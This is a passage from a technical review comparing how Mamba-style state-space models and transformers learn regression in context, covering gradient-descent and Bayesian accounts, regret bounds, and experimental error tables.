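This is the averaged step with $\eta=1-\alpha$, except that $\beta$ rescales the new term. It contains no $xx^{\top}$ and never compares a prediction with an output. The paper's title says that trained Mamba "emulates" online gradient descent, but its abstract more accurately calls the rule a variant. Substituting the update into itself gives the prediction

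$$\hat y_q = x_q\cdot\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{i+1}\beta\;y_{N-i}\,x_{N-i} .$$

So the layer in effect takes one gradient step on the whole prompt, and the newest example counts about twice as much as the oldest. The factor $\beta$ approaches 2 for long prompts because the other weights in the sum add up to only about one half.

### How training reaches this solution

Let $B$ and $C$ be the parts of $W_B$ and $W_C$ that act on the input $x$. The prediction depends on $B$ and $C$ only through the $d\times d$ matrix $C^{\top}B$, which should be a multiple of the identity so that the layer treats all directions alike. The column $b$ of $W_B$ that acts on $y$ should satisfy $C^{\top}b=0$ so that it does not affect the prediction.

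Training could also stall where $C^{\top}B$ is diagonal with some zeros on the diagonal, because the gradient is zero there too. A layer stuck there would ignore some coordinates of the input. The proof rules this out with high probability, provided the hidden state of each coordinate has on the order of $d^2$ numbers (ignoring logarithmic factors), the learning rate is small and the prompt is long enough relative to $d$. Random columns with that many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal entries of $C^{\top}B$ hardly interfere with one another. Each diagonal entry moves towards its target at a rate set by the squared lengths of the corresponding columns of $C$ and $B$. These lengths stay large throughout training, so the remaining distance shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps.

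That is a substantive result about training, since many earlier analyses merged the weight matrices or chose a convenient starting point. But it does not show that Mamba tends to learn an online rule rather than some other one. A single layer with this fixed decay must sum the products $y_i x_i$ with geometrically declining weights, whatever $W_B$ and $W_C$ are. Training finds the right matrix to apply to that sum, but the decay that makes the rule look online is an assumption.

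Jiang and colleagues checked part of this assumption by also training the weights $w_\Delta$, which would make the step size depend on the token. The length of $w_\Delta$ fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs, which they interpret as convergence to zero. But it had nearly levelled off, falling by only about 0.01 in the last 20 epochs.

### How accurate the learned update is

Their bound on the loss is $3d(d+1)/2N$. It falls as $1/N$, like the known bound for a one-layer transformer with linear attention. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the bound is $3(d+1)/N$. With $d = 20$ dimensions and $N = 40$ examples, it is about 1.6, so it does not guarantee that the model does better than always answering zero.

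The exact error is much lower. From the formula for $\beta$ it works out as

$$\frac{d+1}{N_{\text{eff}}+d+1},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\alpha}{3(1-\alpha)}\approx 0.96\,N .$$

If all examples had equal weight, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would equal $N$, and the formula would give the error of linear attention with the best learning rate. The decay therefore has the same effect as removing about 4% of the layer's examples. In 10 dimensions, Jiang and colleagues report losses that correspond to errors of 0.533 for Mamba and 0.524 for linear attention after 10 examples, and 0.140 for Mamba and 0.136 for linear attention after 70.

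The next table gives calculated errors for 20 dimensions. The decay of the averaged update matches the prompt length in each column, and the true online step uses its best constant learning rate, $1/22$.

| Method | 40 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on all examples (linear attention) | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Averaged update learned by the one-layer Mamba | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| True online gradient descent, one pass | 0.16 | 0.01 |
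| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers learn in context by different mechanisms, though in their setting the predictions differ only by slightly more weight on recent examples. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* shows that linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent, and the trained Mamba layer does slightly worse than that. True online gradient descent does much better because each example removes, on average, 1/22 of the remaining error. Neither rule explains how the full Mamba networks come close to least squares after 40 examples.

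The experiments agree well with the theory. The main one used 4 dimensions, 80 state numbers per coordinate, 50 examples per prompt and 3,000 training prompts. After training, $C^{\top}B$ was close to diagonal, and the estimate's direction moved closer to that of $w$ as the layer processed the prompt. The measured loss matched the exact formula for prompts of 4 to 80 examples. In a harder test, with 20 dimensions and only 18 examples, the error was 0.56, compared with the formula's 0.55. Least squares would have an error of 0.10.

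Hidden states far smaller than the proof requires also worked. In 4 dimensions, a state of 8 numbers gave about the predicted loss. But the state needs at least as many numbers as the input has dimensions, because otherwise $C^{\top}B$ misses some directions. Mamba usually uses 16 numbers per channel, so in 20 dimensions this mechanism would miss at least four directions and have an error of at least 0.2. The regression models of 2024 did far better, so a single block in those models cannot be using this exact mechanism.

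The fixed decay also affects the layer's error on prompts longer than those in training. If a layer trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions receives more, its calculated error falls from 0.35 to 0.29 at 80 examples, then rises to 0.39 at 400. The weights in the sum add up to more than they did in training, so the estimate of $w$ becomes too long. Grazzi and colleagues' deep Mamba models also got worse on long noiseless prompts, and a scale learned for one prompt length may be part of the reason.

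### Representing gradient descent and learning it

Several constructions show that recurrent layers can implement gradient descent, but not that training leads them to do so. In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024) designed a recurrent layer called GRIL to carry out gradient descent. It takes a window of three tokens, $x_t$, $y_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, adds the product $y_t x_t^{\top}$ to its state, and multiplies the state by the next input to predict the next output. One GRIL layer performs one gradient step on all the examples so far.

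For further steps, each layer also accumulates the sum of $x_t x_t^{\top}$. This is consistent with the argument about diagonal gates, because storing a matrix is easier than multiplying the state by it. A diagonal recurrence can store each product $x_a x_b$ as a separate number. The layer can then do the multiplication when it reads out its state, and the next layer continues from the improved estimate.

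When Tian and colleagues trained a single GRIL layer from random weights, both its predictions and its parameters closely matched one step of gradient descent. Stacked layers reproduced several steps. This is stronger evidence than a construction, which shows only that suitable weights exist, but it concerns GRIL rather than Mamba. GRIL's window and readout supply exactly the products that gradient descent needs, and removing either one about doubled the loss. Jiang and colleagues used only Mamba's own recurrence because they suspected that adding a local attention window might introduce a transformer's ability to learn in context.

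Tian and colleagues chose a step on the whole batch over an online update for two reasons. The result of an online update depends on the order of the examples, although the order carries no information, and the gradient from a single example is noisy. For comparison they also trained DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture with the state update

$$Z_t=Z_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-Z_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

With $x$ as the key and $y$ as the value, DeltaNet's update is the true online gradient descent step, including the error correction that Mamba's diagonal gate cannot provide. DeltaNet reached a lower loss than one gradient step, as the errors calculated for true online gradient descent suggest it would.

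Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, analysed gated linear attention, a family that includes Mamba. It is linear attention in which a gate scales the old state before each addition. They proved that one such layer can take a gradient step in which each example has its own weight. With a single number $g_t$ as the gate at token $t$, the weight on example $i$ of $n$ is

$$\omega_i=g_{i+1}\,g_{i+2}\cdots g_{n+1}.$$

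If each gate equals $\alpha$, the weights are powers of $\alpha$, which is the pattern in the trained layer of Jiang and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also worked out the best weights when the examples in a prompt come from different but related functions. For isotropic inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they are proportional to

$$\bigl(R+(d+\sigma^2+1)I\bigr)^{-1}r ,$$

where $R$ holds the correlations between the examples' functions and $r$ their correlations with the query's function. In ordinary regression all the examples share one function, every correlation is 1 and the best weights are equal. Forgetting can then only do harm. If the early examples come from an unrelated function, their best weights are zero and forgetting helps.

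This analysis identifies the best solution and proves, under a mild condition, that it is unique up to scale, but does not examine whether training reaches it. In experiments, gated layers reached the best possible loss in some settings when special tokens in the prompt marked where one function ended and the next began, but they did worse without these tokens. Only Jiang and colleagues' theorem shows that training a Mamba-style layer on regression produces a gradient-like update, and it covers only the simplest such layer.

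### Functions that need a nonlinear gate

For some functions a running sum of $yx$ contains no information about the direction that matters. In *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, Junsoo Oh, Wei Huang and Taiji Suzuki study *single-index* functions, which depend on the input only through its component along one direction:

$$y=g(\beta\cdot x)\pm\tau .$$

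Here $g$ is a polynomial that stays the same in all prompts, and $\tau$ is small noise with a random sign. The direction $\beta$, a unit vector, changes from prompt to prompt but only involves the same $r$ of the $d$ coordinates. A model can learn $g$ and the relevant coordinates in training, but it has to find $\beta$ from the prompt.

Their experiments used $g(z)=(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$. For a standard normal $z$, the average of $z^4$ is 3 and that of $z^2$ is 1, so the average of $(z^3-3z)\,z$ is $3-3=0$. The products $y_i x_i$ therefore average to zero, and a linear attention layer that sums them gets only noise. The same sum with $y^3$ in place of $y$ averages to about $22\,\beta$ per example (ignoring the noise), so a layer has to transform the outputs nonlinearly to extract the direction $\beta$.

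Mamba's gate can do this. In the one-layer model of Oh and colleagues, the fraction of the state that example $j$ replaces depends on its output, $g_j=\sigma(y_j/\rho+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. They set $b$ to a large negative number, so every $g_j$ is tiny and the layer forgets almost nothing. But the layer adds $g_j y_j$ times the input's features to its state, and for very negative $b$

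$$g_j\,y_j\approx e^{b}\Bigl(y_j+\frac{y_j^2}{\rho}+\frac{y_j^3}{2\rho^2}+\dots\Bigr).$$

The cubic term contains the missing information. Here the gate keeps all the examples and reshapes their outputs, whereas in the work on corrupted examples it selected which ones to keep. A small feed-forward network after the Mamba layer then learns $g$.

The features are all polynomials of the input coordinates up to degree two. The squared terms matter when $g$ is even, because the sign of $\beta\cdot x$ then doesn't affect the output and no transformation of $y$ correlates with $x$ itself.

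### Sample complexity and experiments

Two exponents describe how hard $g$ is to learn. The *information exponent* is the degree of the lowest-degree Hermite polynomial ($z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on) that $g$ correlates with. The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that can be reached by transforming the output. If $g$ is a polynomial, its generative exponent is 2 if $g$ is even and 1 otherwise, while its degree and information exponent can be arbitrarily large. The example has degree 3, information exponent 3 and generative exponent 1.

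Oh and colleagues compare their result with two earlier theorems for transformers, one by Oko and colleagues and one by Nishikawa and colleagues. The table shows how the sufficient number of samples grows, up to a constant factor in each exponent.

| Model | In training | In the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $d$ to the information exponent | $r$ to the degree of $g$ |
| Softmax attention | $d$ to the information exponent | $r$ to the generative exponent |
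| Mamba | $d$ to the generative exponent | $r$ to the generative exponent |

At test time, Mamba matches softmax attention, and both improve on linear attention. Like Mamba, softmax attention transforms the outputs nonlinearly, though by a different operation. Mamba's advantage in training comes from the feed-forward network after the Mamba layer, whose nonlinearity also lowers the exponent. These results are all upper bounds, so they do not prove that a softmax transformer needs more training data than Mamba, and Oh and colleagues leave that question open.

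The theorem also assumes a much simplified form of training, which takes a single gradient step on the Mamba layer, freezes it, and then fits the output weights of the feed-forward network. The prompt lengths it requires are impractical. Taken at face value, without constants or logarithms, the conditions for $r=8$ and $d=32$ require about 500 examples in a test prompt and more than $10^{29}$ in a training prompt. In the experiments, the training prompts had 64 examples and the test prompts had 1 to 40.

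Those experiments compared an ordinary 12-layer Mamba with a 6-layer GPT-2-style transformer of similar size. The two models predicted about equally well, and both did better than kernel regression, a standard nonlinear method, even when kernel regression used only the relevant coordinates. Changing $d$ from 32 to 16 made little difference. Raising $r$ from 8 to 16 made both models worse, as expected if they had learned to ignore the irrelevant coordinates.

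When training prompts had only 16 examples, the transformer did much worse and Mamba's performance hardly changed. Oh and colleagues take this as evidence that Mamba has lower training requirements. But the test prompts had up to 40 examples, and a standard GPT-2 learns a separate encoding for each position, so the encodings past the 16th example would have received no training. The transformer's failure may therefore come from its positional encoding, which Grazzi and colleagues removed from their transformer for this reason. Comparing the two models on only the first 16 examples would show whether it does.

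### How the two accounts combine

The layer-wise account describes how a prediction changes with depth, and the recurrent account describes how one layer gathers evidence from the prompt. A deep Mamba could do both. Li and colleagues proved that $L$ layers of gated linear attention can take $L$ gradient steps, though each position has its own estimate because a recurrent layer can use only the examples up to that point.

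The two-example prompt shows what this changes. Leave out the decay and multiply each layer's sum by $\frac12$. After the first layer, the estimate is $(1,0)$ at the first example and $(1.5,0.5)$ at the second. The first example's leftover output is $2-1=1$ and the second's is $1-2=-1$. The second layer adds

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1\cdot(1,0)-1\cdot(1,1)\bigr)=(0,-0.5)$$

and reaches $(1.5,0)$. A method that could see both examples at every position would reach $(1.25,0)$ at this stage. With the examples in reverse order, the first layer still ends at $(1.5,0.5)$, but the second reaches $(1.75,0.5)$.

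Mamba's recurrence cannot correct errors within a single layer, but the second layer does, so depth can make up for this limit of the averaged update. The calculation also shows that a prediction can depend on the order of the examples even when no layer forgets anything.

So the accounts conflict only if one of them claims to describe the whole computation. The stronger versions make different predictions for a network trained on 20-dimensional regression with 40 examples:

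| Account | If later layers are removed | If the examples are reordered |
|---|---|---|
| One layer learns by the averaged update | error stays near 0.35 | prediction changes |
| One layer learns by true online steps | error stays at 0.16 or above | prediction changes |
| Layers refine, each using all the examples at every position | error rises with each layer removed | prediction stays the same |
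| Layers refine, each reading in order | error rises with each layer removed | intermediate estimates change, the final prediction much less |

The evidence on depth favours refinement across layers. Grazzi and colleagues probed Mamba and found that its error on linear functions fell with depth. Park and colleagues' two-layer Mamba models also did poorly, although they were separate models, not deeper ones with layers removed. The idea that one layer does all the learning better fits Fu and colleagues' LSTM, whose predictions did not improve with depth.

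The best evidence for a recency effect in trained Mamba models comes from the classification experiments of Li, Lu and colleagues, where corrupted examples did the most harm when they were placed next to the query. But the fast forgetting behind that effect would hurt performance in regression.

Reordering the examples in regression gives limited evidence about how a deep Mamba works inside if one looks only at the final prediction, because any accurate model must be nearly insensitive to order at its output. Least squares gives the same answer for every order. A model whose error exceeds that of least squares by a small amount $\epsilon$ must stay close to that answer, so reversing a random prompt can change its prediction by at most $4\epsilon$ in mean square. For comparison, reversing 40 examples would change the one-layer averaged update by about 0.035.

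A test should therefore focus on the early blocks, where the estimate is still poor. One could run a trained Mamba on a prompt and on the same prompt reversed, and recover the weight vector implied by its predictions after every block. If the first blocks favour recent examples and later blocks remove that bias, the network learns example by example along the prompt and refines the estimate with depth. If the weight vectors from the two orders already agree after the first few blocks, while the error is still large, the recurrence is only adding up the examples, and the online-learning account explains little.

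## The view that both approximate Bayesian prediction

The Bayesian view describes what the models predict, while gradient steps from layer to layer and running updates along the prompt are accounts of how Mamba might compute its prediction. Both architectures are trained on squared error, and the Bayes predictor has the lowest expected squared error for a given task distribution, so a well-trained model of either kind should end up close to it. This is roughly what happens on prompts like those in training. But many algorithms compute the same Bayes predictor, so being close to it doesn't show how a model works. The Bayesian view is more useful for measuring what each architecture needs to get close, which differs between Mamba and transformers.

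### The Bayes predictor for linear regression

Suppose the program draws each coordinate of $w$ from the standard normal distribution, which is called the prior, and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every output. Given some examples, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. A weight vector gets a high posterior probability if it was likely beforehand and fits the examples well. The best prediction under squared error averages the predictions of all weight vectors, each weighted by its posterior probability. For linear functions this is the same as predicting with the average weight vector, which, as *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) sets out, is the ridge regression estimate

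$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y .$$

For standard normal inputs, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that the expected error of this predictor is the sum of the posterior variances of the weights. This sum measures the uncertainty about $w$ that remains after seeing the examples, which no method can remove. As the noise shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches least squares with the shortest weight vector, so least squares was the right benchmark for the noiseless experiments.

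In a one-dimensional example with $\sigma^2=1$, the inputs are 1 and 2 and the outputs are 3 and 5. The sum of $x_iy_i$ is 13 and the sum of $x_i^2$ is 5. Least squares gives $13/5=2.6$. The Bayes estimate is $13/(5+1)\approx 2.17$, because the prior makes large weights unlikely and pulls the estimate towards zero.

### Many algorithms, one predictor

At least three procedures give 2.17. One is a direct solver, which computes the two sums and divides. Another is gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty of $w^2$. With a step size of 0.05, it goes through 1.3, 1.82 and 2.03 and converges to 2.17.

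Recursive least squares processes one example at a time. It keeps an estimate $w$, initially 0, and a precision, initially 1. Each example adds $x^2$ to the precision and then moves the estimate by $x(y-wx)$ divided by the new precision. The first example raises the precision to 2 and the estimate to $3/2=1.5$. For the second example, the precision becomes 6, the prediction is 3, and the error is 2, so the estimate becomes $1.5+2\cdot 2/6\approx 2.17$. The estimate is exactly the Bayes estimate after every example, so processing examples one at a time does not in itself reduce accuracy.

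The outputs alone cannot distinguish these procedures. The literature on transformers has the same ambiguity. The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) collects work that describes transformers' in-context regression variously as ridge regression, gradient descent or kernel smoothing.

A steady shortfall from the Bayes predictor is a little more informative. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) describes a small recurrent network that learned noisy linear regression. With twice as many examples as dimensions, it stayed about 17% short of the Bayes predictor from 10 to 40 dimensions. The paper attributes the gap to the network building its estimate incrementally. But recursive least squares is also incremental and has no gap, so the more likely cause is the network's cruder update, which gradually loses old evidence and doesn't correct for how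 the inputs overlap. The one-layer Mamba of Jiang and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Changing the prior

The Bayesian view predicts that a model trained on a different task distribution should learn a different predictor. Results on sparse regression support this. The prior there allows only three nonzero weights, and the transformer, and very probably Mamba too, exploited that constraint.

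A finite list of training functions gives a sharper test. If every training prompt uses one of the weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ with equal probability, the Bayes predictor is no longer ridge regression but a weighted average over the list,

$$\hat w=\sum_{m} p_m w^{(m)},\qquad p_m\propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \bigl(y_i-w^{(m)}\cdot x_i\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this the memorizing solution and ridge regression the generalizing one. The two give nearly the same predictions when the list is long and there are many examples of a listed function, but their predictions differ for functions not on the list.

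Garg and colleagues' transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did not learn the memorizing solution, which would have left an error of about 0.5 or more on new functions. It came close to the Bayes predictor for the normal distribution those functions were drawn from, rather than the Bayes predictor for the 10,000 functions themselves. A purely Bayesian account has to explain this mismatch, and the limits of the model and its training must be part of the explanation.

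The same goes for other failures, such as S4's on linear regression and the transformer's when trained on parity alone. The Bayes predictor minimizes expected squared error, but whether a model learns it depends on the architecture.

### Regret and three capabilities

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied how closely each architecture can follow the Bayes predictor along a whole prompt. They measure this by the cumulative regret after $T$ steps,

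$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y_{t+1}-\hat y^{\,\mathrm{Bayes}}_{t+1})^2\bigr],$$

which adds up the extra error at every position. Garg and colleagues' training loss also counts every position, so a model that minimizes it minimizes the regret. Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ means that the model never catches up. If it grows more slowly, the average extra error per step goes to zero.

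The data are noisy linear regression with one addition. The output at step $s$ need not belong to the input at step $s$. It is $y_s=w\cdot x_{\rho(s)}+\text{noise}$, where $\rho(s)$ is the same step or an earlier one. The Bayes predictor then has to do three things:

- *Assemble evidence*: multiply each output by the input that produced it, which may be in another token.
- *Maintain an estimate*: combine these products into an estimate of $w$, with suitable weights.
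- *Look up the relevant input*: find the input that will produce the next output, and apply the estimate to it.

Arda and colleagues consider models with linear or softmax attention, any number of layers, and a window of the last $L$ tokens. The SSMs they consider are recurrences with a short convolution and a transition that is either fixed, as in S4, or dependent on the input, as in Mamba. Their theorems concern the best weights that exist for each model, whether or not training would find them.

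### Weighting examples by age

In ordinary regression, each token contains an input and its own output, so the only difficulty is maintaining the estimate. Arda and colleagues prove that one layer of linear attention, or one SSM layer with a fixed transition, can at best weight each product $x_sy_s$ by its age. The weights cannot depend on how many examples the model has read. Under this restriction, the best linear attention gives, to leading order, equal weight to every example in its window, while the best SSM uses weights that decay exponentially.

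In the one-dimensional case, let $w$, the inputs and the noise all have variance 1. Each product $x_sy_s$ equals $w$ on average, with an error of variance 3, of which 2 comes from the variation in $x_s^2$ and 1 from the noise. With a fixed set of weights, the estimate is too small early in the prompt because the weights in use don't yet add up to 1. Later, the estimate still averages over a limited number of examples, so some of the error in these products remains.

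With weight $1/L$ on each of the last $L$ examples, the early error adds up to about $L/3$ and the error from noise to $3T/L$. For $T=100$ the best window is 30, and the total is $10+10=20$. With weights $(1-\alpha)\alpha^u$ on an example of age $u$, the layer averages over the equivalent of $W=(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ examples, and the two errors are about $W/4$ and $3T/W$. The best $W$ is about 35, so $\alpha\approx 0.944$ and the total is $8.7+8.7\approx 17.3$. The exponential weights do better because they put 0.056 on the newest example instead of 0.033, so the estimate reaches its full size sooner.

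No other weighting by age improves on this. In general the regret is at least $\zeta\sqrt T$, apart from terms that grow more slowly, with

$$\zeta=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\lambda_i+\sum_j\lambda_j+\sigma^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the prior variance of $w$ in direction $i$ (for standard inputs). In the example $\lambda=1$ and $v=3$, so $\zeta=\sqrt3$ and the floor at $T=100$ is about 17. The SSM reaches the floor, and linear attention exceeds it by at least the factor $2/\sqrt3$, or about 15%. The gap widens if $w$ varies more in some directions than in others, because the SSM can use a different decay rate for each direction, whereas attention has one window for all of them. Both need enough width to represent every dimension of $w$, and with less than that their regret grows in proportion to $T$.

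### How much the exponential advantage means

These figures leave out the smaller terms, which are still sizable at $T=100$. The next table gives exact calculations for the same case and includes a rule that divides the running sum of products by the number of examples read so far.

| Weights on past examples | Leading term, $T=100$ | Regret, $T=100$ | Regret, $T=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, over the best window | 20 | 13 | 188 |
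| Exponential, with the best decay | 17 | 11 | 162 |
| Equal, divided by the current count | – | 11 | 20 |

Always answering zero would give a regret of 95 at $T=100$. The floor drops from 17 to about 11, mainly because calculating regret involves subtracting the Bayes predictor's own errors, which total 5.

The last row shows how much the SSM's advantage depends on the restriction to fixed weights. Since $w$ never changes, an old example is as informative as a new one, and the Bayes predictor gives the same weight to all of them, lowering it as more arrive. Exponential forgetting is a way of coping with not knowing how long the prompt has been. Arda and colleagues show in an appendix that if a layer of either kind divides by the count, the regret grows only with $\log T$. With one more layer, both can also correct for how much the inputs happened to vary, and the regret stays bounded. (In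 the example, the correction that they analyse has a bound of about 84, nearly all of it from the first few examples. Dividing by the count does better until the prompt reaches about $10^{18}$ examples.)

The advantage also disappears when models are scored at one known length, because equal weights are then best. This is why linear attention slightly outperformed the one-layer Mamba that Jiang and colleagues trained. The effect would not have been visible in the 20-dimensional experiments of 2024 either. For 40 examples with little noise, the formula gives a best attention window of about 50, which is longer than the prompt.

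Arda and colleagues checked the theory by training both one-layer models from random weights on two-dimensional regression. At each of four prompt lengths from 512 to 4,096, linear attention had its lowest average regret at the predicted window. At the longest length, they recovered the weights that the best trained models gave to past examples. These differed from the predicted weights by 13.5% for attention and 15.6% for the SSM.

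### What practical models learn first

Full transformers and Mamba-2 are not restricted to weighting by age, but training might still lead them towards the weighting their core operation favours. Arda and colleagues tested this by training a one-layer Mamba-2 and a one-layer LLaMA-type transformer, which has softmax attention and encodes positions by rotating the keys and queries. Each model had to estimate a hidden number from 128 noisy observations. In one version of the task the number stayed the same, so the Bayes predictor weights all observations equally. In the other it drifted, and the Bayes predictor gives an observation of age $u$ the weight $0.1\cdot 0.9^u$.

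| Hidden number | Transformer's error | Mamba-2's error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.32% | 0.61% |
| Drifting | 8.0% | 1.9% |

The errors are squared distances from the Bayes estimate, averaged over 20 training runs and scaled so that always answering zero would score 100%. The transformer had a lower error than Mamba-2 in 19 of the 20 runs with a constant number, but Mamba-2 had the lower error in all 20 runs with a drifting one. Each model had learned weights closer to those its architecture favours. Mamba-2 still gave recent observations too much weight when the number was constant.

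Arda and colleagues reduced both models' errors without changing their architectures, by starting each model from weights nudged towards the other's favoured solution. Mamba-2's error on the constant number fell by 60%, and the transformer's error on the drifting one fell by 70%. For Mamba-2, the nudge used some of the state to add up the observations and some to count them, and relied on the layer's normalization to divide the sum by the count. So Mamba-2 can compute a running average, although it doesn't readily learn to.

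Training also lasted only 450 updates. When Arda and colleagues extended it to 1,800 in two runs, the transformer learned the exponential weights too and kept its lead on the constant number. The regression models of 2024 trained for 500,000 steps, so a preference that fades this quickly may not have affected them much.

### Outputs that refer to earlier positions

In the next case, each output belongs to the input $K$ steps earlier. A single attention layer fails at this task, however wide it is and however many tokens it keeps. Even with all the necessary inputs and outputs available, it cannot both pair each output with the right input and combine the pairs. Two attention layers are enough, because the first fetches the input from $K$ steps back and the second maintains the estimate. A single SSM layer is enough if its convolution spans $K+1$ tokens, because the convolution does the pairing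 and the recurrence maintains the estimate.

The SSM's advantage is memory. It stores one state, whose size depends only on the dimension of $w$, and the last $K$ tokens for the convolution. Attention uses the same window to reach back $K$ steps and to average over examples. Arda and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, with or without softmax, this window must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$ to keep regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. If $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt T$, the SSM achieves the same rate with less memory.

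They tested this on a task in which the model predicts rewards. Each step names one of 30 options and gives a number that affects the chance of a reward. The reward, 0 or 1, arrives 16 steps later. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a predictor that ignores the prompt, and 1 means it matches the Bayes predictor.

The one-layer transformer scored below 0.01. A two-layer transformer of width 16 scored about 0 with a window of 16 tokens, 0.20 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Mamba-2 stayed near 0 until its convolution spanned 17 tokens, and then improved mainly with the size of its state. Among the models that scored at least 0.8, the smallest transformer stored 25,697 numbers and the smallest Mamba-2 stored 4,909, a ratio of 5.2. Both totals include the models' parameters. To store what they kept from the prompt, the transformer used 16,384 numbers and Mamba-2 used 1,072, a ratio of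 about 15. In a second task with a simpler reward rule, the ratio of the totals was 2.2.

The results show what the architectures can do rather than what training usually achieves, because Arda and colleagues started both models with weights that pointed to the right delay and reported the best of at least 20 runs for each configuration. They also had to widen Mamba-2's convolution well beyond the 4 tokens they used in the one-layer comparison. An ordinary convolution is wide enough for Garg and colleagues' protocol, where each output comes right after its input.

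### Looking up an input by content

Attention has the advantage when the model must find the relevant input by a label rather than at a fixed distance. In this task, every token also carries one of $R$ keys. The keys come in rounds, with a new random order in each round, and an output belongs to the input that had the same key in the previous round. This resembles the random-vector retrieval task on which Mamba did badly, but the model also has to learn $w$ from noisy data.

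An imprecise lookup is good enough for assembling evidence. If the model multiplies an output by a mixture of the right input and several wrong ones, the wrong products average out to zero over many examples. Errors in the final prediction don't average out this way, because the model must apply its estimate to one particular input. Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention with any fixed number of layers has regret proportional to the prompt's length, however wide the model is. The same holds for SSMs whose gates are linear functions of the token.

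Softmax attention can solve the problem using short keys. The keys in this task are unit vectors whose inner products with one another are below $1/3$ in absolute value. The number of such vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the width of the keys only needs to be proportional to $\log R$. Suppose attention multiplies the inner products by 12 before taking the exponential. The right key then outweighs any wrong one by a factor of at least $e^{12-4}\approx 2{,}981$. With 32 keys and one token for each, the right token gets about 99% of the weight.

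An SSM has to keep the $R$ candidate inputs distinct in its state. Arda and colleagues give a construction whose state grows in proportion to $R$, using selection with sigmoid gates in the first layer. They also prove that no SSM of this kind with a fixed number of layers can do this with a state that grows more slowly than $R/\log R$. This is what they mean by an exponential width advantage for attention.

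In experiments with two-layer models, they looked for the smallest width at which the score reached 0.8:

| Number of keys | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | not reached at 16,384 |

Mamba-2's width quadrupled whenever the number of keys doubled, faster than the theory requires. Part of this is probably a training problem. With 128 keys, Mamba-2 scored 0.28 at width 8,192 but only 0.19 at 16,384, although the wider model could have matched the narrower one by leaving the extra state unused. It did reach 0.8 with 128 keys in the task with the simpler reward rule. Both models also benefited from first training on an auxiliary task that taught them to match rewards with their sources.

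The transformer's width advantage does not necessarily mean it uses less memory, because it stores keys and values for every token in its 256-token window. With 32 keys, it kept 12,288 numbers across its two layers, while Mamba-2 kept 2,048. The comparison clearly favored the transformer only with 128 keys, where Mamba-2 failed with 32,768 numbers and the transformer needed 24,576.

Selection also matters less than the theorem suggests. When Arda and colleagues fixed Mamba-2's transition but kept its other nonlinear operations, it succeeded in the same 8 of 24 configurations as the full model. It failed in all of them only when they also made what it writes to the state a simple product of linear functions. Some sharp nonlinearity is necessary, but in Mamba-2 it can be in more than one place.

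### Selective SSMs as Bayesian filters

In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) make the much stronger claim that trained selective SSMs perform Bayesian inference, while transformers only perform empirical risk minimization (ERM). That is, transformers choose the predictor that minimizes squared error on the prompt.

Their tasks are sequences rather than regression problems. A hidden quantity $z_t$ changes by a linear rule plus noise, each observation $x_t$ is a noisy linear function of $z_t$, and the model has to predict the next observation. If the rule and the noise levels are known, the Kalman filter computes the Bayes estimate of $z_t$. In one dimension, with $z_t=a z_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, it is

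$$\hat z_t=(1-K_t)\,a\,\hat z_{t-1}+K_t\,x_t ,$$

where the gain $K_t$ depends on the noise levels and the step number. This has the same form as Mamba's recurrence, with $(1-K_t)a$ as the decay and $K_t$ as the weight of the new token. (The general version in the paper has $A-K_tC$ where the algebra gives $A-K_tCA$, but a gate could supply either.)

The match is real but doesn't depend on selection. The gain doesn't depend on the observations and quickly settles to a constant. After that, an SSM with a fixed transition could run the same filter. Before the gain settles, the gates would have to depend on the step number. Zhang and Xing define gates that receive only the current observation, but their proof lets the gates use a step counter. Selection could matter more when the model has to infer the rule itself from the prompt.

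Zhang and Xing's first theorem states that the predictions of a trained selective SSM converge to those of the Bayes predictor as the number of training tasks and the length of the prompt grow. The theorem assumes that the gates are expressive enough and that training finds a global optimum. Under these assumptions, convergence follows because the Bayes predictor minimizes expected squared error. The same argument applies to any sufficiently expressive transformer. Zhang and Xing also claim that training makes the gates imitate a standard algorithm for estimating the hidden rule, but they support this by analogy instead of deriving it.

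### Correlated noise and the comparison with transformers

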